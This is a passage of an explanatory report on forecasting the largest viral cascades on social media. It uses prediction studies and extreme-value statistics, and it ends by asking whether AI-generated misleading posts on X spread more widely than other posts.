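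### The same songs in eight worlds

Observational data can't show directly how much luck matters, because each post has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by observing several histories of the same songs. On their website, often called the Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

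Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their choices gave a measure of each song's quality free of social influence. The others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started from zero. The worlds had the same songs and starting conditions and similar audiences, so nobody could have used knowledge of the songs or audiences to predict how the worlds would differ.

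The worlds produced different hits. Songs with high quality scores rarely did badly and songs with low scores rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the participants who chose independently. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of placing them at random on a grid. This made the download counts more prominent, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

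Recommendation feeds also give more exposure to items that have done well so far. If they work like the ranked list, the process that makes the tail heavier also makes it harder to predict which items will end up there. The best songs had the least predictable share of downloads, so a good judge of quality could pick a set of candidates but not the winner among them.

The Music Lab experiment had only 48 songs, and participants could take part only once and could not share opinions with each other. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets. But no song started with a famous artist's following, and an author's audience is the most useful information available in advance on Twitter. The Music Lab therefore shows how much luck remains when the audience is the same, which differs from the unexplained half in the Twitter data.

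### Predicting after the spread has begun

Social influence makes a winner hard to predict beforehand, but it may make the winner easier to predict soon after the start, because an early lead reinforces itself. Ormerod and Evans (2010), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, cite a re-analysis of the Music Lab data that found this effect. They also simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each of which switched to a new behavior once a large enough share of its neighbors had. Information about the starting agents and their neighbors explained between 22 and 35 percent of the variance in cascade size, depending on the type of network. Adding information about the surroundings of agents who switched in the first step raised this to between 32 and 46 percent, though this requires observing the start of the cascade.

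Checking a cascade's early size makes it much easier to pick out the large ones. In Goel and colleagues' Twitter data, one cascade in 100,000 reached 1,000 posts, compared with one in 25 of those that had reached 100. A cascade that has reached 100 posts is therefore 4,000 times as likely to reach 1,000 as a new one, and identifying it requires no model or knowledge of the content. Most of this gain comes from excluding cascades that have already stopped spreading.

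A fair test has to remove this easy gain. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues did so with photos shared on Facebook in June 2013. They took all cascades that had reached k reshares and asked whether each would grow past the group's median final size. Half of them do by definition, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Under a power law with tail index α, the median is 2^(1/α) × k. They found α to be about 1.1, which puts the median close to 2k, so the task is roughly to predict whether a cascade will double.

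After a photo's first five reshares, the model predicted whether it would reach ten with 79.5 percent accuracy on a set of 150,572 photos. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen photo that reached ten reshares above a randomly chosen one that didn't, was 0.877, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features describing the speed of the first reshares gave 78 percent accuracy by themselves, while content features alone gave 55.8 percent. Accuracy rose with the number of reshares observed, so it was easier to predict whether a cascade with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

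Doubling is a modest target, though. A cascade with five reshares has to double ten times to pass 5,000, and if each doubling has an even chance, about one in 1,024 will. If forecasts that a cascade will double once are right four times in five, the odds for the cascades they pick improve only to about one in 640, unless the forecasts also carry information about later doublings. They probably carry some, but Cheng and colleagues found that early reshares were less useful for predicting which cascades would grow largest among those with at least 1,000 reshares than among those with at least 100.

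They also tested the Music Lab idea on a real platform by studying copies of the same photo. They grouped 38,073 cascades into 983 sets, each made up of identical photos uploaded by different users. Typically one or a few copies in a set collected most of the reshares. Given the early spread of ten copies, the model picked the one that grew largest 49.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. So when many channels upload near-identical AI-generated clips, a moderator can't tell from the content alone which copy to watch.

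### Do newer models do better?

Some recent papers report much higher accuracy. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) studied 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities, including suspected AI-generated images. It reports an AUC of 0.83 for predicting the success of single posts and 0.998 for predicting the spread of whole cascades. The 0.83 is believable as a forecast made in advance, because the single-post model uses only text and image features. The model's 87 percent accuracy is less impressive, because only the top 20 percent of posts counted as viral, so always answering "not viral" would be right 80 percent of the time.

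The 0.998 does not measure forecasting accuracy, because the content features are averages and counts over all of a cascade's posts, which exist only after the reposting has happened. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts that a classifier had flagged as misinformation or as AI-generated. These counts put a lower limit on a cascade's size, since a cascade with 20 flagged posts must contain at least 20 posts. The target, structural virality, is also close to a measure of size in this data. Unless a repost was an explicit crosspost, the researchers linked it to the post just before it in time, which turns most cascades into chains. In a chain of n posts, the average distance between two posts is (n + 1)/3, so structural virality increases with length. The model is therefore largely recovering the length of a cascade from a count of its posts.

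Standard tests of peeking models usually divide cascades at random into a training set and a test set, so the training set includes cascades from the same period as the test set, and even from later. The model can then learn about bursts of activity that a real forecaster could not yet have seen. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, compared random splits with splits by date. On citations of physics papers, splitting by date raised the errors of seven models by 38 to 151 percent, and the model that was best under the random split lost its lead. Part of the rise may come from a change in the task, because papers are observed at different ages when the data are split by date. Peng and colleagues present the citation data as their clearest case, and say that the size of the effect varies between data sets.

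Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, used 788,873 Reddit posts and mostly information from the time of posting: the text, the community, the hour and the topics drawing readers to Wikipedia that week. They deliberately split the data at random because they were asking whether a post fits the current public mood, not how to forecast next year's posts. The AUC was 0.836. The model flagged 53 percent of the posts in the top tenth, and 31.9 percent of the posts it flagged were in that tenth.

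Posts flagged this way are more than three times as likely to be large as posts picked at random, but "large" here means the top tenth of posts, which is not rare. The table applies the same rates (53 percent of large posts caught, 12.1 percent of the others flagged by mistake) to rarer targets.

| How common large posts are | Large posts per million | Caught | Flagged by mistake | Share of flagged posts that are large |
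|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7%, as in the Reddit test | 97,000 | 51,500 | 109,500 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 530 | 121,200 | 1 in 230 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 121,300 | 1 in 23,000 |

The AUC is the same in every row because it does not depend on how common large posts are. A moderator would have to review about 121,000 posts to catch five of the ten largest in a million. A model might separate the most extreme posts from the rest better than this, but nothing in these studies suggests it would do so well enough to make the review list short.

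### What language models add

A language model can read a caption, describe an image and recognize a joke, so it might extract more information from content than older methods. The best test so far is *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, for which Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) collected 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities between March and May 2025. Google's Gemini labeled each meme's images, text, tone, template and target audience, and a separate model used the labels to predict which memes would count as viral. They trained this second model on memes posted up to May 15 and tested it on later ones.

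Dogan and colleagues scored predictions by PR AUC, which averages precision (the share of flagged posts that are truly viral) over all levels of recall (the share of viral posts flagged). About 4.7 percent of the memes counted as viral, so random ranking would score about 0.05. Predictions from the Gemini labels scored 0.13 at best, the same as the best of three neural networks trained directly on the text and images. The researchers call this a "content ceiling". Predictions from information about the author, the community and the post's movement through Reddit's rankings scored 0.35.

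With all features, the model's score rose from 0.43 after 30 minutes of observation to 0.65 after two hours and 0.80 after seven. The later scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers' definition of virality includes a post's peak growth rate, which is also a model input.

Asking a language model directly does not seem to help either. Somvanshi and colleagues describe Reddit-V, a 2025 benchmark of 25,000 posts, on which models trained for the task predicted better than several language models without that training. The language models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may find signals they missed. But stronger models would still face the problem seen in the Music Lab, where the songs' appeal to a similar audience had already been measured and the worlds still produced different hits.

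*Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts the shape of a post's growth curve on X, given its eventual scale, but not which posts will go viral. Its data set has 348 posts for training and 86 for testing, far too few to contain a one-in-a-million hit.

### One post or many

Before a post is published, a forecaster can judge it several times more likely than another to spread widely, based mainly on the author's audience and record. Even the likelier post has only a very small chance of this, so the forecast for a single post should be a probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction. Once the post is spreading, the forecaster can update that probability as reshares or views arrive and rank the fastest-growing posts. This is good enough for a watch list, though the posts on it have already reached some of their audience.

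AI-generated content probably makes the first of these forecasts harder. In the Twitter studies, the most useful information available before posting was the author's past success, and a new channel has no track record. A forecast for it would have to rely mostly on content, which explained less than 5 percent of the variance on Twitter. The Kuaishou data suggested that a small following limits success less on recommendation feeds, so even an established account's record may be a weaker guide there.

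Being unable to tell new AI channels apart hurts forecasts for individual channels more than forecasts for the group. A forecaster can still record how many of the group's posts pass 10,000 or 100,000 views and expect a similar rate next month if the platform and the producers behave as before. These counts are reliable only for sizes that the group's posts have already reached many times.

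## How do extreme-value methods estimate cascades larger than most of those seen?

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events larger than most or all of those on record will occur. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes. The method fits a curve to only the largest observations and extends it past the end of the data. The analyst sets aside ordinary posts, which make up nearly all of any sample, because they provide little information about the shape of the tail. Two theorems justify this approach by showing that the largest values of almost any distribution follow one of a few standard curves.

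### The largest post in each period

The older approach, *block maxima*, divides the record into equal periods, such as weeks, and keeps only the largest cascade from each. Suppose a week has n independent posts, and S(x) is the survival function of cascade size. The largest cascade is no bigger than x only if all n are, which has probability (1 − S(x))^n. When S(x) is small, this is very close to e^(−n·S(x)).

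The first theorem says that if the maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into any stable pattern as n grows, that pattern has the form

P(largest ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)),

where z is the size after subtracting one constant and dividing by another. This is the *generalized extreme value distribution*. Its *shape parameter* ξ describes the tail. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with ξ = 1/α, zero means a thinner tail such as the normal or lognormal, and a negative ξ means that sizes have a fixed upper limit.

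A forecast of the largest post is uncertain even when the distribution is known exactly. In the earlier example with α = 1.4 and a minimum of 10 views, one post in a million should pass 193,000 views. The largest of a million posts has a 90 percent chance of getting between 88,000 and 1.6 million views.

Block maxima waste data, since a busy week may contain five very large posts and a quiet week none.

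### Posts above a threshold

The *peaks over threshold* approach, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, keeps every observation above a high cut-off u. The second theorem says that if u is high enough, these exceedances approximately follow the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(size above x, given that it is above u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ is the shape parameter from before, and σ is a scale parameter that sets how far posts above the threshold typically exceed it. If σ equals ξu, the formula reduces to the power law (x/u)^(−α). Multiplying the formula by the share of posts above u gives the chance that any given post exceeds x.

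The distribution has a useful property called threshold stability. If it holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is below 1, the average excess over v is therefore

average excess over v = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v.

*Predictability of extreme events in social media* (Miotto and Altmann, 2014) fitted this distribution to views of 16.2 million YouTube videos, posts in Usenet discussion threads, votes on Stack Overflow questions and views of papers in the journal PLOS ONE. The data were divided into 59 groups, for example by video category, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the distribution in 52 of them. The tail index α ranged from 0.50 to 4.36. Differences in α matter more at larger sizes. If two groups have equally many posts above 10,000 views, but one has α = 1.3 and the other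 α = 2, the first will have about 25 times as many above a million, so a single tail fitted to the pooled data would describe neither group well.

### Choosing the threshold and estimating ξ

The threshold u must be high enough to exclude ordinary posts that don't follow the tail distribution, but low enough to leave enough posts for a reliable estimate. Analysts usually choose it with a *mean-excess plot*, which shows the average excess over each possible threshold. They set u where the plot becomes roughly straight. The slope of the straight part is ξ/(1 − ξ), which is 1 when ξ = 0.5 and 3 when ξ = 0.75.

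Once u is fixed, maximum likelihood gives both ξ and σ. The *Hill estimator* is simpler. It is the inverse of the formula for α that Clauset and colleagues use:

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

where k is the number of exceedances. Suppose four posts pass a threshold of 100,000 shares, with 120,000, 150,000, 250,000 and 900,000. The estimate of ξ is 0.93, or α = 1.08. Without the largest post it is 0.50, or α = 2.0. With so few exceedances, one post can decide whether the variance appears infinite.

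With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about ξ/√k for the Hill estimator and (1 + ξ)/√k for maximum likelihood. To separate α = 1.2 from α = 1.4 by two standard errors, an analyst therefore needs about 170 exceedances with the Hill estimator and nearly 900 with maximum likelihood. The Hill estimator is more precise because it assumes a pure power law above the threshold, but it is biased when that assumption fails.

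A third tool, the *maximum-to-sum test*, checks whether the mean and variance are finite. The analyst divides the largest observation by the sum of all observations and tracks this ratio as the sample grows. If the mean is finite, the ratio tends to zero. The same test on the squared observations checks the variance.

### Twenty viral conspiracy posts a year

Bessi (2016), in *On the statistical properties of viral misinformation in online social media*, applied these tools to 345,054 posts made from 2010 to 2014 by 328 US Facebook pages that promoted conspiracy theories and myths. Cascade size is the number of times a post was shared.

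Bessi first checked whether the posts were independent draws from one distribution. If they were, the nth post would have a one-in-n chance of setting a new record, so a sequence of this length should contain about 13 records. The raw counts failed this check. Bessi then rescaled them by the pages' activity, for example doubling the shares of a post from a week with half as many posts as the busiest week. The rescaled counts passed, and Bessi used them for most of the analysis.

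The maximum-to-sum ratio fell toward zero for the shares but not for their squares, which suggests a finite mean and an infinite variance. The mean-excess plot became straight at about 10,000 shares. The table's first three columns show Bessi's maximum-likelihood results for five thresholds. The last column shows how many posts the curve fitted at 10,000 shares predicts above each higher threshold.

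| Threshold (rescaled shares) | Posts above it | ξ (standard error) | α = 1/ξ | Posts predicted by the 10,000 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,408 | 0.770 (0.022) | 1.30 | |
| 25,000 | 2,153 | 0.800 (0.039) | 1.25 | 2,148 |
| 50,000 | 884 | 0.737 (0.059) | 1.36 | 903 |
| 100,000 | 399 | 0.746 (0.087) | 1.34 | 374 |
| 150,000 | 223 | 0.726 (0.120) | 1.38 | 222 |

The estimates of ξ agree within their errors, and the curve fitted to posts above 10,000 predicts the number above 150,000 almost exactly. Those 223 largest posts were among the 6,408 used in the fit, so this is not a test on new data, but they had little weight in it. The α of about 1.3 is also close to the 1.4 estimated from the Twitter cascades.

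Bessi then estimated how often very large posts appear. If posts above a high threshold arrive independently at a constant rate, they form a *Poisson process*, and the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution. The waiting times between posts with more than 750,000 rescaled shares were uncorrelated and approximately exponential. Bessi reports similar results for posts with more than 250,000 raw shares, which appeared every 18.5 days on average, or about 20 times a year.

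Bayesian updating lets the forecaster revise this rate as new posts arrive. Bessi described uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution based on 38 waiting times totaling 702 days. Its mean is 38/702, or 0.054 posts a day. If the next such post arrives after 60 days, the mean becomes 39/762, or 0.051 posts a day, and the forecast for the next year falls from 19.8 to 18.7 posts.

The number in any one year is less certain than Bessi's formula implies. The formula forecasts the next 365 days by multiplying the gamma distribution by 365. That covers uncertainty about the average yearly number, with a 95 percent range of about 13 to 25. The actual number also varies by chance around its average, which widens the range to about 9 to 30. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, make the same distinction for losses from floods and storms, and warn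 that the usual methods capture only the uncertainty in the estimates.

### From 250,000 shares to a million

Forecasts for larger sizes combine the rate at which posts pass a high threshold with the shape of the tail above it. Bessi reports ξ = 0.769 for the raw counts. If the power law holds from 250,000 shares upward, the fraction of posts above that size that also pass a million is 4^(−1/0.769), or about 16 percent. At 19.8 posts a year above 250,000, about 3.3 a year would pass a million.

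The uncertainty about ξ is larger than the differences between the five estimates suggest, and a reasonable interval has to allow for it. At the highest threshold the standard error is 0.12, so ξ could plausibly lie between 0.49 and 0.96. Over that range, the expected number of posts above a million runs from 1.2 to 4.7 a year. Adding uncertainty about the rate and chance variation between years gives a 95 percent interval of zero to eight for one year's count.

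A *return level* answers the reverse question: what size should one post exceed, on average, in T years? If λ posts a year pass the threshold u, the answer is

return level = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1),

or u × (λT)^ξ for a pure power law. The one-year return level is then about 2.5 million shares, with a range of 1.1 to 4.4 million as ξ varies from 0.49 to 0.96. The ten-year level is 14.6 million, and its range is 3.3 to 40 million. Uncertainty about ξ affects the return level much more strongly as the period gets longer.

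### The rate was probably not constant

Bessi's record covers 1,826 days, but the waiting times between its 39 posts above 250,000 shares add up to only 702 days. If the list of waiting times is complete, all 39 posts fell within two years, and the other three years contained none. If such posts occurred at random at a constant rate, the chance that all 39 would fall within some 702-day stretch of the record would be less than one in 100 trillion.

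Bessi's tests could not detect this, because waiting times between posts exclude the time before the first post and after the last. The raw counts did fail the test of independence, which was a sign of the problem. The large posts probably came late in the record, because both Facebook's user base and the pages' output were growing.

The rate of 20 a year therefore comes from one busy period, while the average over the full five years is 7.8. The recent rate is the better forecast if conditions stay as they were at the end of them, but it is too low if growth continues.

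The Bayesian update corrects such errors slowly. It gives the 702 days the same weight as any later 702 days, so if the true rate doubled, the estimate would take almost two years to move halfway to the new rate.

### Posts above the threshold were smaller than the tail predicts

Posts with more than 250,000 shares averaged about 467,000 shares, which is their *expected shortfall*. The fitted tail predicts about twice as much. Under a pure power law, the expected shortfall above a threshold u is u/(1 − ξ), which is 984,000 for u = 250,000 and ξ = 0.746. The five fits in the table give between 955,000 and 1.25 million.

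It isn't clear whether the 467,000 average comes from raw or rescaled counts. Bessi gives it in the part of the paper that uses rescaled counts, but elsewhere the paper applies the 250,000 threshold to raw counts. The fitted tail implies about 115 rescaled posts above 250,000, three times the 39 in the raw data. A forecaster who multiplied 467,000 by 20 posts a year might be combining the average from one set of counts with the rate from the other.

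Chance accounts for part of the gap. Under the fitted tail, half of the posts above 250,000 shares stay below about 420,000, and the average depends on a few much larger ones. A sample of 115 posts without an unusually large cascade would average about 700,000. But an average as low as 467,000 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples of 115 posts. For samples of 39 posts, the chance is higher, but at most about 5 percent.

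The tail probably becomes thinner somewhere above 150,000 shares, as it did for the most-watched videos on Kuaishou. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe two ways to model this. A *truncated* tail follows the power law up to a fixed limit and stops there. A *tempered* tail multiplies the power law by a factor that falls off faster at large sizes:

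P(size above x) = c × x^(−α) × e^(−(βx)^τ).

They found truncation in German flood losses, where the 15 largest yearly totals from 1980 to 2013 fell below the line a power law predicts. Tempering described Norwegian fire claims better. One reason they give for tempering is that insurers inspect the largest claims more strictly. Limits on what people share or what feeds show could have a similar effect on cascade sizes.

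The tail of the Facebook share counts seems more likely to thin gradually than to follow a power law up to a fixed cutoff. To bring the average down to 467,000 shares, a power law with α = 1.34 would have to stop at about 1.2 million, far below the number of people on Facebook.

A pure power law above 250,000 would match 467,000 only if ξ were 0.465. That corresponds to α = 2.15 and a finite variance, contrary to Bessi's maximum-to-sum test. The table shows how the forecasts change with this value of ξ and with the five-year average rate.

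| Posts above 250,000 a year | ξ | Posts above 1 million a year | One-year return level | Ten-year return level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 0.769 | 3.3 | 2.5 million | 14.6 million |
| 19.8 | 0.465 | 1.0 | 1.0 million | 2.9 million |
| 7.8 | 0.769 | 1.3 | 1.2 million | 7.1 million |
| 7.8 | 0.465 | 0.4 | 650,000 | 1.9 million |

All four rows are based on the same five years of posts, but their estimates of the number of posts above a million differ by a factor of eight. So a forecast from these data should give a range about that wide, rather than only the first row's estimate.

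### Tails with an upper limit

When the fitted tail has an infinite mean (ξ above 1), an analyst can still calculate a shadow mean by combining the tail with a known upper limit H. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* describes the calculation. The analyst first transforms each observation Y above a lower limit L into

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

If Y is far below H, Z is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. The transformed data therefore have no ceiling, and the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them in the usual way. Transforming the fitted curve back to the original scale gives a finite mean:

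shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), with k = ασ/H,

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, available in standard software.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They set H at the world population of 7.7 billion. The transformation changes a death toll of 150 million to 151.5 million, and a toll of half of humanity to 5.3 billion. Fitting the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths gave ξ = 1.62. The shadow mean of these epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, and their sample mean was 13.9 million.

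For posts, the shadow mean matters most when α is close to or below 1. In the earlier example with α = 0.9, a minimum of 10 views and a limit of 300 million, the shadow mean is about 440 views per post. Counting every post above the limit as exactly 300 million views gives about 470. The way the analyst applies the limit therefore matters little, and far less than α. The posts in Bessi's data have a finite mean even without a limit, so their correction is small unless the limit is close to the sizes already seen.

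The shadow mean also depends on the power law being right. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) disputes this for the epidemics. Corral fitted a lognormal distribution to the same 72 events and drew artificial samples from it. Although a lognormal has a finite mean, the samples reproduced the straight mean-excess plot and the maximum-to-sum ratio that did not fall. With 72 observations, the ratio can converge so slowly that it appears not to converge at all. Corral also found that the estimated α rose with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. The standard error of Cirillo and Taleb's ξ is 0.52, so their data do not rule out a value below 1.

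Bessi's estimates are more reliable because they are based on thousands of posts and ξ barely changes between 10,000 and 150,000 shares. But Bessi did not compare the power law with a lognormal, which, like any other thinning tail, would produce the low average above 250,000.

### Four objections and the replies to them

The most common objection to these methods concerns the choice of threshold. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) compares more than 40 methods for choosing it and concludes that no correct threshold exists, because most distributions change gradually from their ordinary part to their tail. When applied to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, methods that fit the generalized Pareto distribution chose thresholds from 14 to 53 millimeters, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall all lay between 108 and 125 millimeters. Estimates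 from methods based mostly on the Hill estimator ranged from 48 to 348 millimeters.

The generalized Pareto fit is thus the safer choice for return levels, at least for rainfall. But rainfall has a much thinner tail than social media data. In simulations by Belzile and Davison, maximum likelihood became less accurate when ξ was 0.5 or more. They add that such tails are rare in applications, but ξ is well above 0.5 for Bessi's posts. A forecaster should at least repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report how much the answer changes. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) argues that treating one threshold as known misstates the uncertainty of return levels, and repeats the choice of threshold on many resampled copies of the data.

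A second problem is that the theory treats large posts as independent, but one news story can set off several of them, and many channels may upload copies of one successful AI-generated clip. Belzile and Davison found that dependence between neighboring observations has little effect on the choice of threshold but can strongly bias return levels. Analysts traditionally group exceedances that occur close together and keep only the largest in each group. The forecast then gives the number of viral episodes, and the analyst has to estimate separately how many large posts an episode contains.

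A third problem is that some recent posts are still gathering shares when the analyst counts them. Insurers have the same difficulty with claims they have not finished paying. Albrecher and Beirlant give a version of the Hill estimator for this case, which divides the ordinary estimate by the fraction of the largest observations that are already final. If the ordinary estimate is 0.6 and three quarters of the top posts have stopped growing, the corrected ξ is 0.8. The method assumes that a post's final size is unrelated to whether it is still growing. This is doubtful, because larger insurance claims take longer to settle and larger posts may also spread for longer. A forecaster can avoid the problem by counting every post at the same age, as Chen and colleagues did with views in the first seven days.

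The hardest objection is that platforms change. A statistician can let the frequency of large events vary over time while keeping ξ fixed. Pacifici and colleagues did this with 4,055 European floods, storms and temperature extremes from 1980 to 2023. Their model multiplies the tail by a time-varying factor called the *scedasis function*, where a factor of 2 means twice as many events above any high threshold. For Facebook, such a factor could replace the constant rate and give more weight to the later years. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (2022) offers tests of whether the frequency has changed when observations depend on each other.

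Changes in how often large cascades occur are harder to measure when recent cascades are still spreading. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) shows that the usual estimate then mixes the change in how often large events occur with the change in how many of them the data show in full. Recent months can appear to have few large cascades only because their posts are still spreading.

Pacifici and colleagues also found that the number of extreme losses per year stayed fairly stable while their share of all recorded losses fell, probably because reporting of smaller losses improved. Similarly, if producers upload many more AI-generated posts that nobody views, the share that goes viral will fall even if the number of viral posts does not. A forecaster who needs the number of large posts should therefore model the monthly count directly.

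These models help little if the platform changes ξ itself, for instance by replacing a feed of friends' posts with recommendations. The 100-year return level from Bessi's data would be 86 million shares, but Facebook has existed only since 2004 and has changed its feed many times, so forecasts of a year or two are easier to defend.

An analyst can instead predict the effect of a new rule by calculating cascade sizes from a model of how people share. Burkholz and Quackenbush (2021), in *Cascade Size Distributions*, give an algorithm that computes the probability of every cascade size on a given network without simulating thousands of cascades. In their example of an epidemic in a small network, the person whose vaccination most reduces the average outbreak size is not the one whose vaccination best prevents the largest outbreaks. The method requires the network and the probability that each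 person passes the item on, which outsiders rarely have for a whole platform. Errors in the sharing model also carry over to the results, as when a constant reposting probability produced too many large cascades on Twitter.

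## Does AI-generated content spread differently from other content?

Existing tail estimates come almost entirely from posts made by people, many of which predate text-to-video tools by years. These estimates apply to AI-generated posts only if those posts spread in roughly the same way. The best evidence on this comes from misleading posts on X, where AI-generated ones received somewhat more reposts, likes and views than the rest. But a forecast of rare events depends on whether this gap grows or shrinks among the most widely spread posts, which nobody has yet measured.

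### A higher mean, a shifted tail and a heavier tail

AI-generated posts could do better than other posts in several ways, with very different consequences for rare events. One way is a *higher mean* with an unchanged tail. In the earlier example, every post gets at least 10 views, α is 1.4 and the average is 35 views. If each AI-generated post that would have had fewer than 100 views gets 12 more, the average for AI-generated posts rises by a third, but no additional post reaches a million views.

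Suppose instead that every AI-generated post gets 37 percent more views than it otherwise would. The average again rises by about a third, but the result is now a *shifted tail*, in which the number of posts above any large size grows by the same factor, 1.37^1.4 or about 1.55, whether that size is 10,000 views or 10 million.

A *heavier tail* means a lower α. If α is 1.3 for AI-generated posts and 1.4 for other posts, and equally many of each pass 10,000 views, then 1.6 times as many AI-generated posts as other posts will pass a million views, and twice as many will pass 10 million. This difference would be barely visible in a comparison of typical posts.

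### Misleading posts on X

X users can write Community Notes, short explanations attached to posts they consider misleading. A note becomes public only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studies the 82,076 misleading posts that had at least one such helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. Gemma 3, a language model from Google, read the notes and identified 6,024 posts (7.33 percent) that were described as AI-generated. When human coders compared pairs of posts, their choices matched the model's labels 92 percent of the time.

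| Average per post | AI-generated | Other misleading posts | Gap | Gap with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 | 17% | 16% |
| Likes | 14,320 | 9,688 | 48% | 19% |
| Impressions (views) | 2.80 million | 2.00 million | 40% | 12% |

The last column comes from a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary far more than chance alone would produce. Drolsbach and colleagues' controls included the month, the author's followers and account age, and the post's topic, tone and type of media. These controls remove most of the gap in likes and views, probably in part because AI-generated posts more often contain an image or video and more often concern entertainment. The result also depends on which controls are used, as the gap in views rose from 12 to 20 percent when the researchers added an indicator for manipulated media.

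The uncontrolled gap is the better starting point for forecasting how far AI-generated posts spread, because the images and light topics are characteristic of these posts. The controlled gap is closer to the effect of AI origin itself, though the data are observational and can't establish a cause. Both columns compare averages, so they can't show whether the tail is shifted or heavier.

The AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts, with 596,000 followers on average compared with 882,000 for the others. Dividing average views by average followers gives about 4.7 views per follower for AI-generated posts and 2.3 for the rest. An author's follower count therefore seems to have mattered less than in the Twitter cascades of 2011 and 2012, perhaps because X's recommendation algorithm now shows people many posts from accounts they don't follow.

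Gemma also rated how believable and how harmful each post was. It rated 77 percent of the AI-generated posts low for believability, compared with 62 percent of the others, and 38 percent low for harmfulness, compared with 28 percent. The two groups had nearly equal shares of high ratings, at about 6 percent for believability and 5 percent for harmfulness. Human coders agreed with Gemma's ratings less often on believability (83 percent) than on harmfulness (98 percent).

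Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, looked at the most popular posts instead of the average. Their data set, CONVEX, has more than 150,000 pairs of a note and the post it refers to, from January 2021 to January 2026. It covers only posts with images or videos, and it includes notes that never got enough support to be shown publicly. About 16 percent of the image entries and 13 percent of the video entries concern AI-generated media. Most of the others concern real footage with a false caption.

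For each month, Chrysidis and colleagues took the top 1 percent of posts by the sum of reposts, likes and replies. They then calculated each category's *virality share*, which is its share of these top posts divided by its share of all posts in the set. A value above 1 means the category is overrepresented among the top posts. Virality share averaged 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos. It was slightly below 1 for miscaptioned media, at 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos, and slightly above 1 for edited media.

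The figure for images, 1.56, is more secure than the one for videos, 1.25. CONVEX has about 66,000 image entries, so the top 1 percent contains at most 660 images, or about 20 a month. One more AI-generated image among those 20 raises that month's virality share by about 0.3. If posts are independent, the overall figures have standard errors of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so 1.56 is well above 1, while 1.25 is only about two standard errors above it.

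### What a virality share of 1.56 implies

Multiplying the size of every post by c multiplies the number of posts above a large size by c^α. If α is 1.4 for both groups, as in the Twitter cascades, a virality share of 1.56 corresponds to c = 1.56^(1/1.4) ≈ 1.37, as if each AI-generated image had 37 percent more engagement than the average image in the set. For videos, the figure is 17 percent. The average includes the AI-generated images, so the gap between them and the other images is larger, about 44 percent.

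These numbers are close to the 40 percent more views and 48 percent more likes in the data of Drolsbach and colleagues, so a shifted tail would account for both studies. The standard deviations in their data allow a rough check, because a pure shift multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. For views, the standard deviation of AI-generated posts was 60 percent higher and the mean only 40 percent higher, as we would expect if the tail were heavier. For likes, the standard deviation was only 22 percent higher and the mean 48 percent higher, which is the opposite pattern. Standard deviations are unreliable when α is below 2, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Neither team estimated α separately for AI-generated and other posts.

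The virality share also reflects likes more than resharing. Posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had about seven likes for every repost, so a sum of reposts, likes and replies consists mostly of likes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts attracted relatively more likes but fewer reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones. The gap in reposts was only 17 percent, which at α = 1.4 means about 25 percent more cascades above any large size for miscaptioned posts.

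Either correction is small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast. Reasonable choices of rate and tail shape gave forecasts for very large Facebook posts that differed by a factor of eight, while the AI shift changes the count by at most a factor of 1.6. A heavier tail would matter more, because the excess would keep growing with size.

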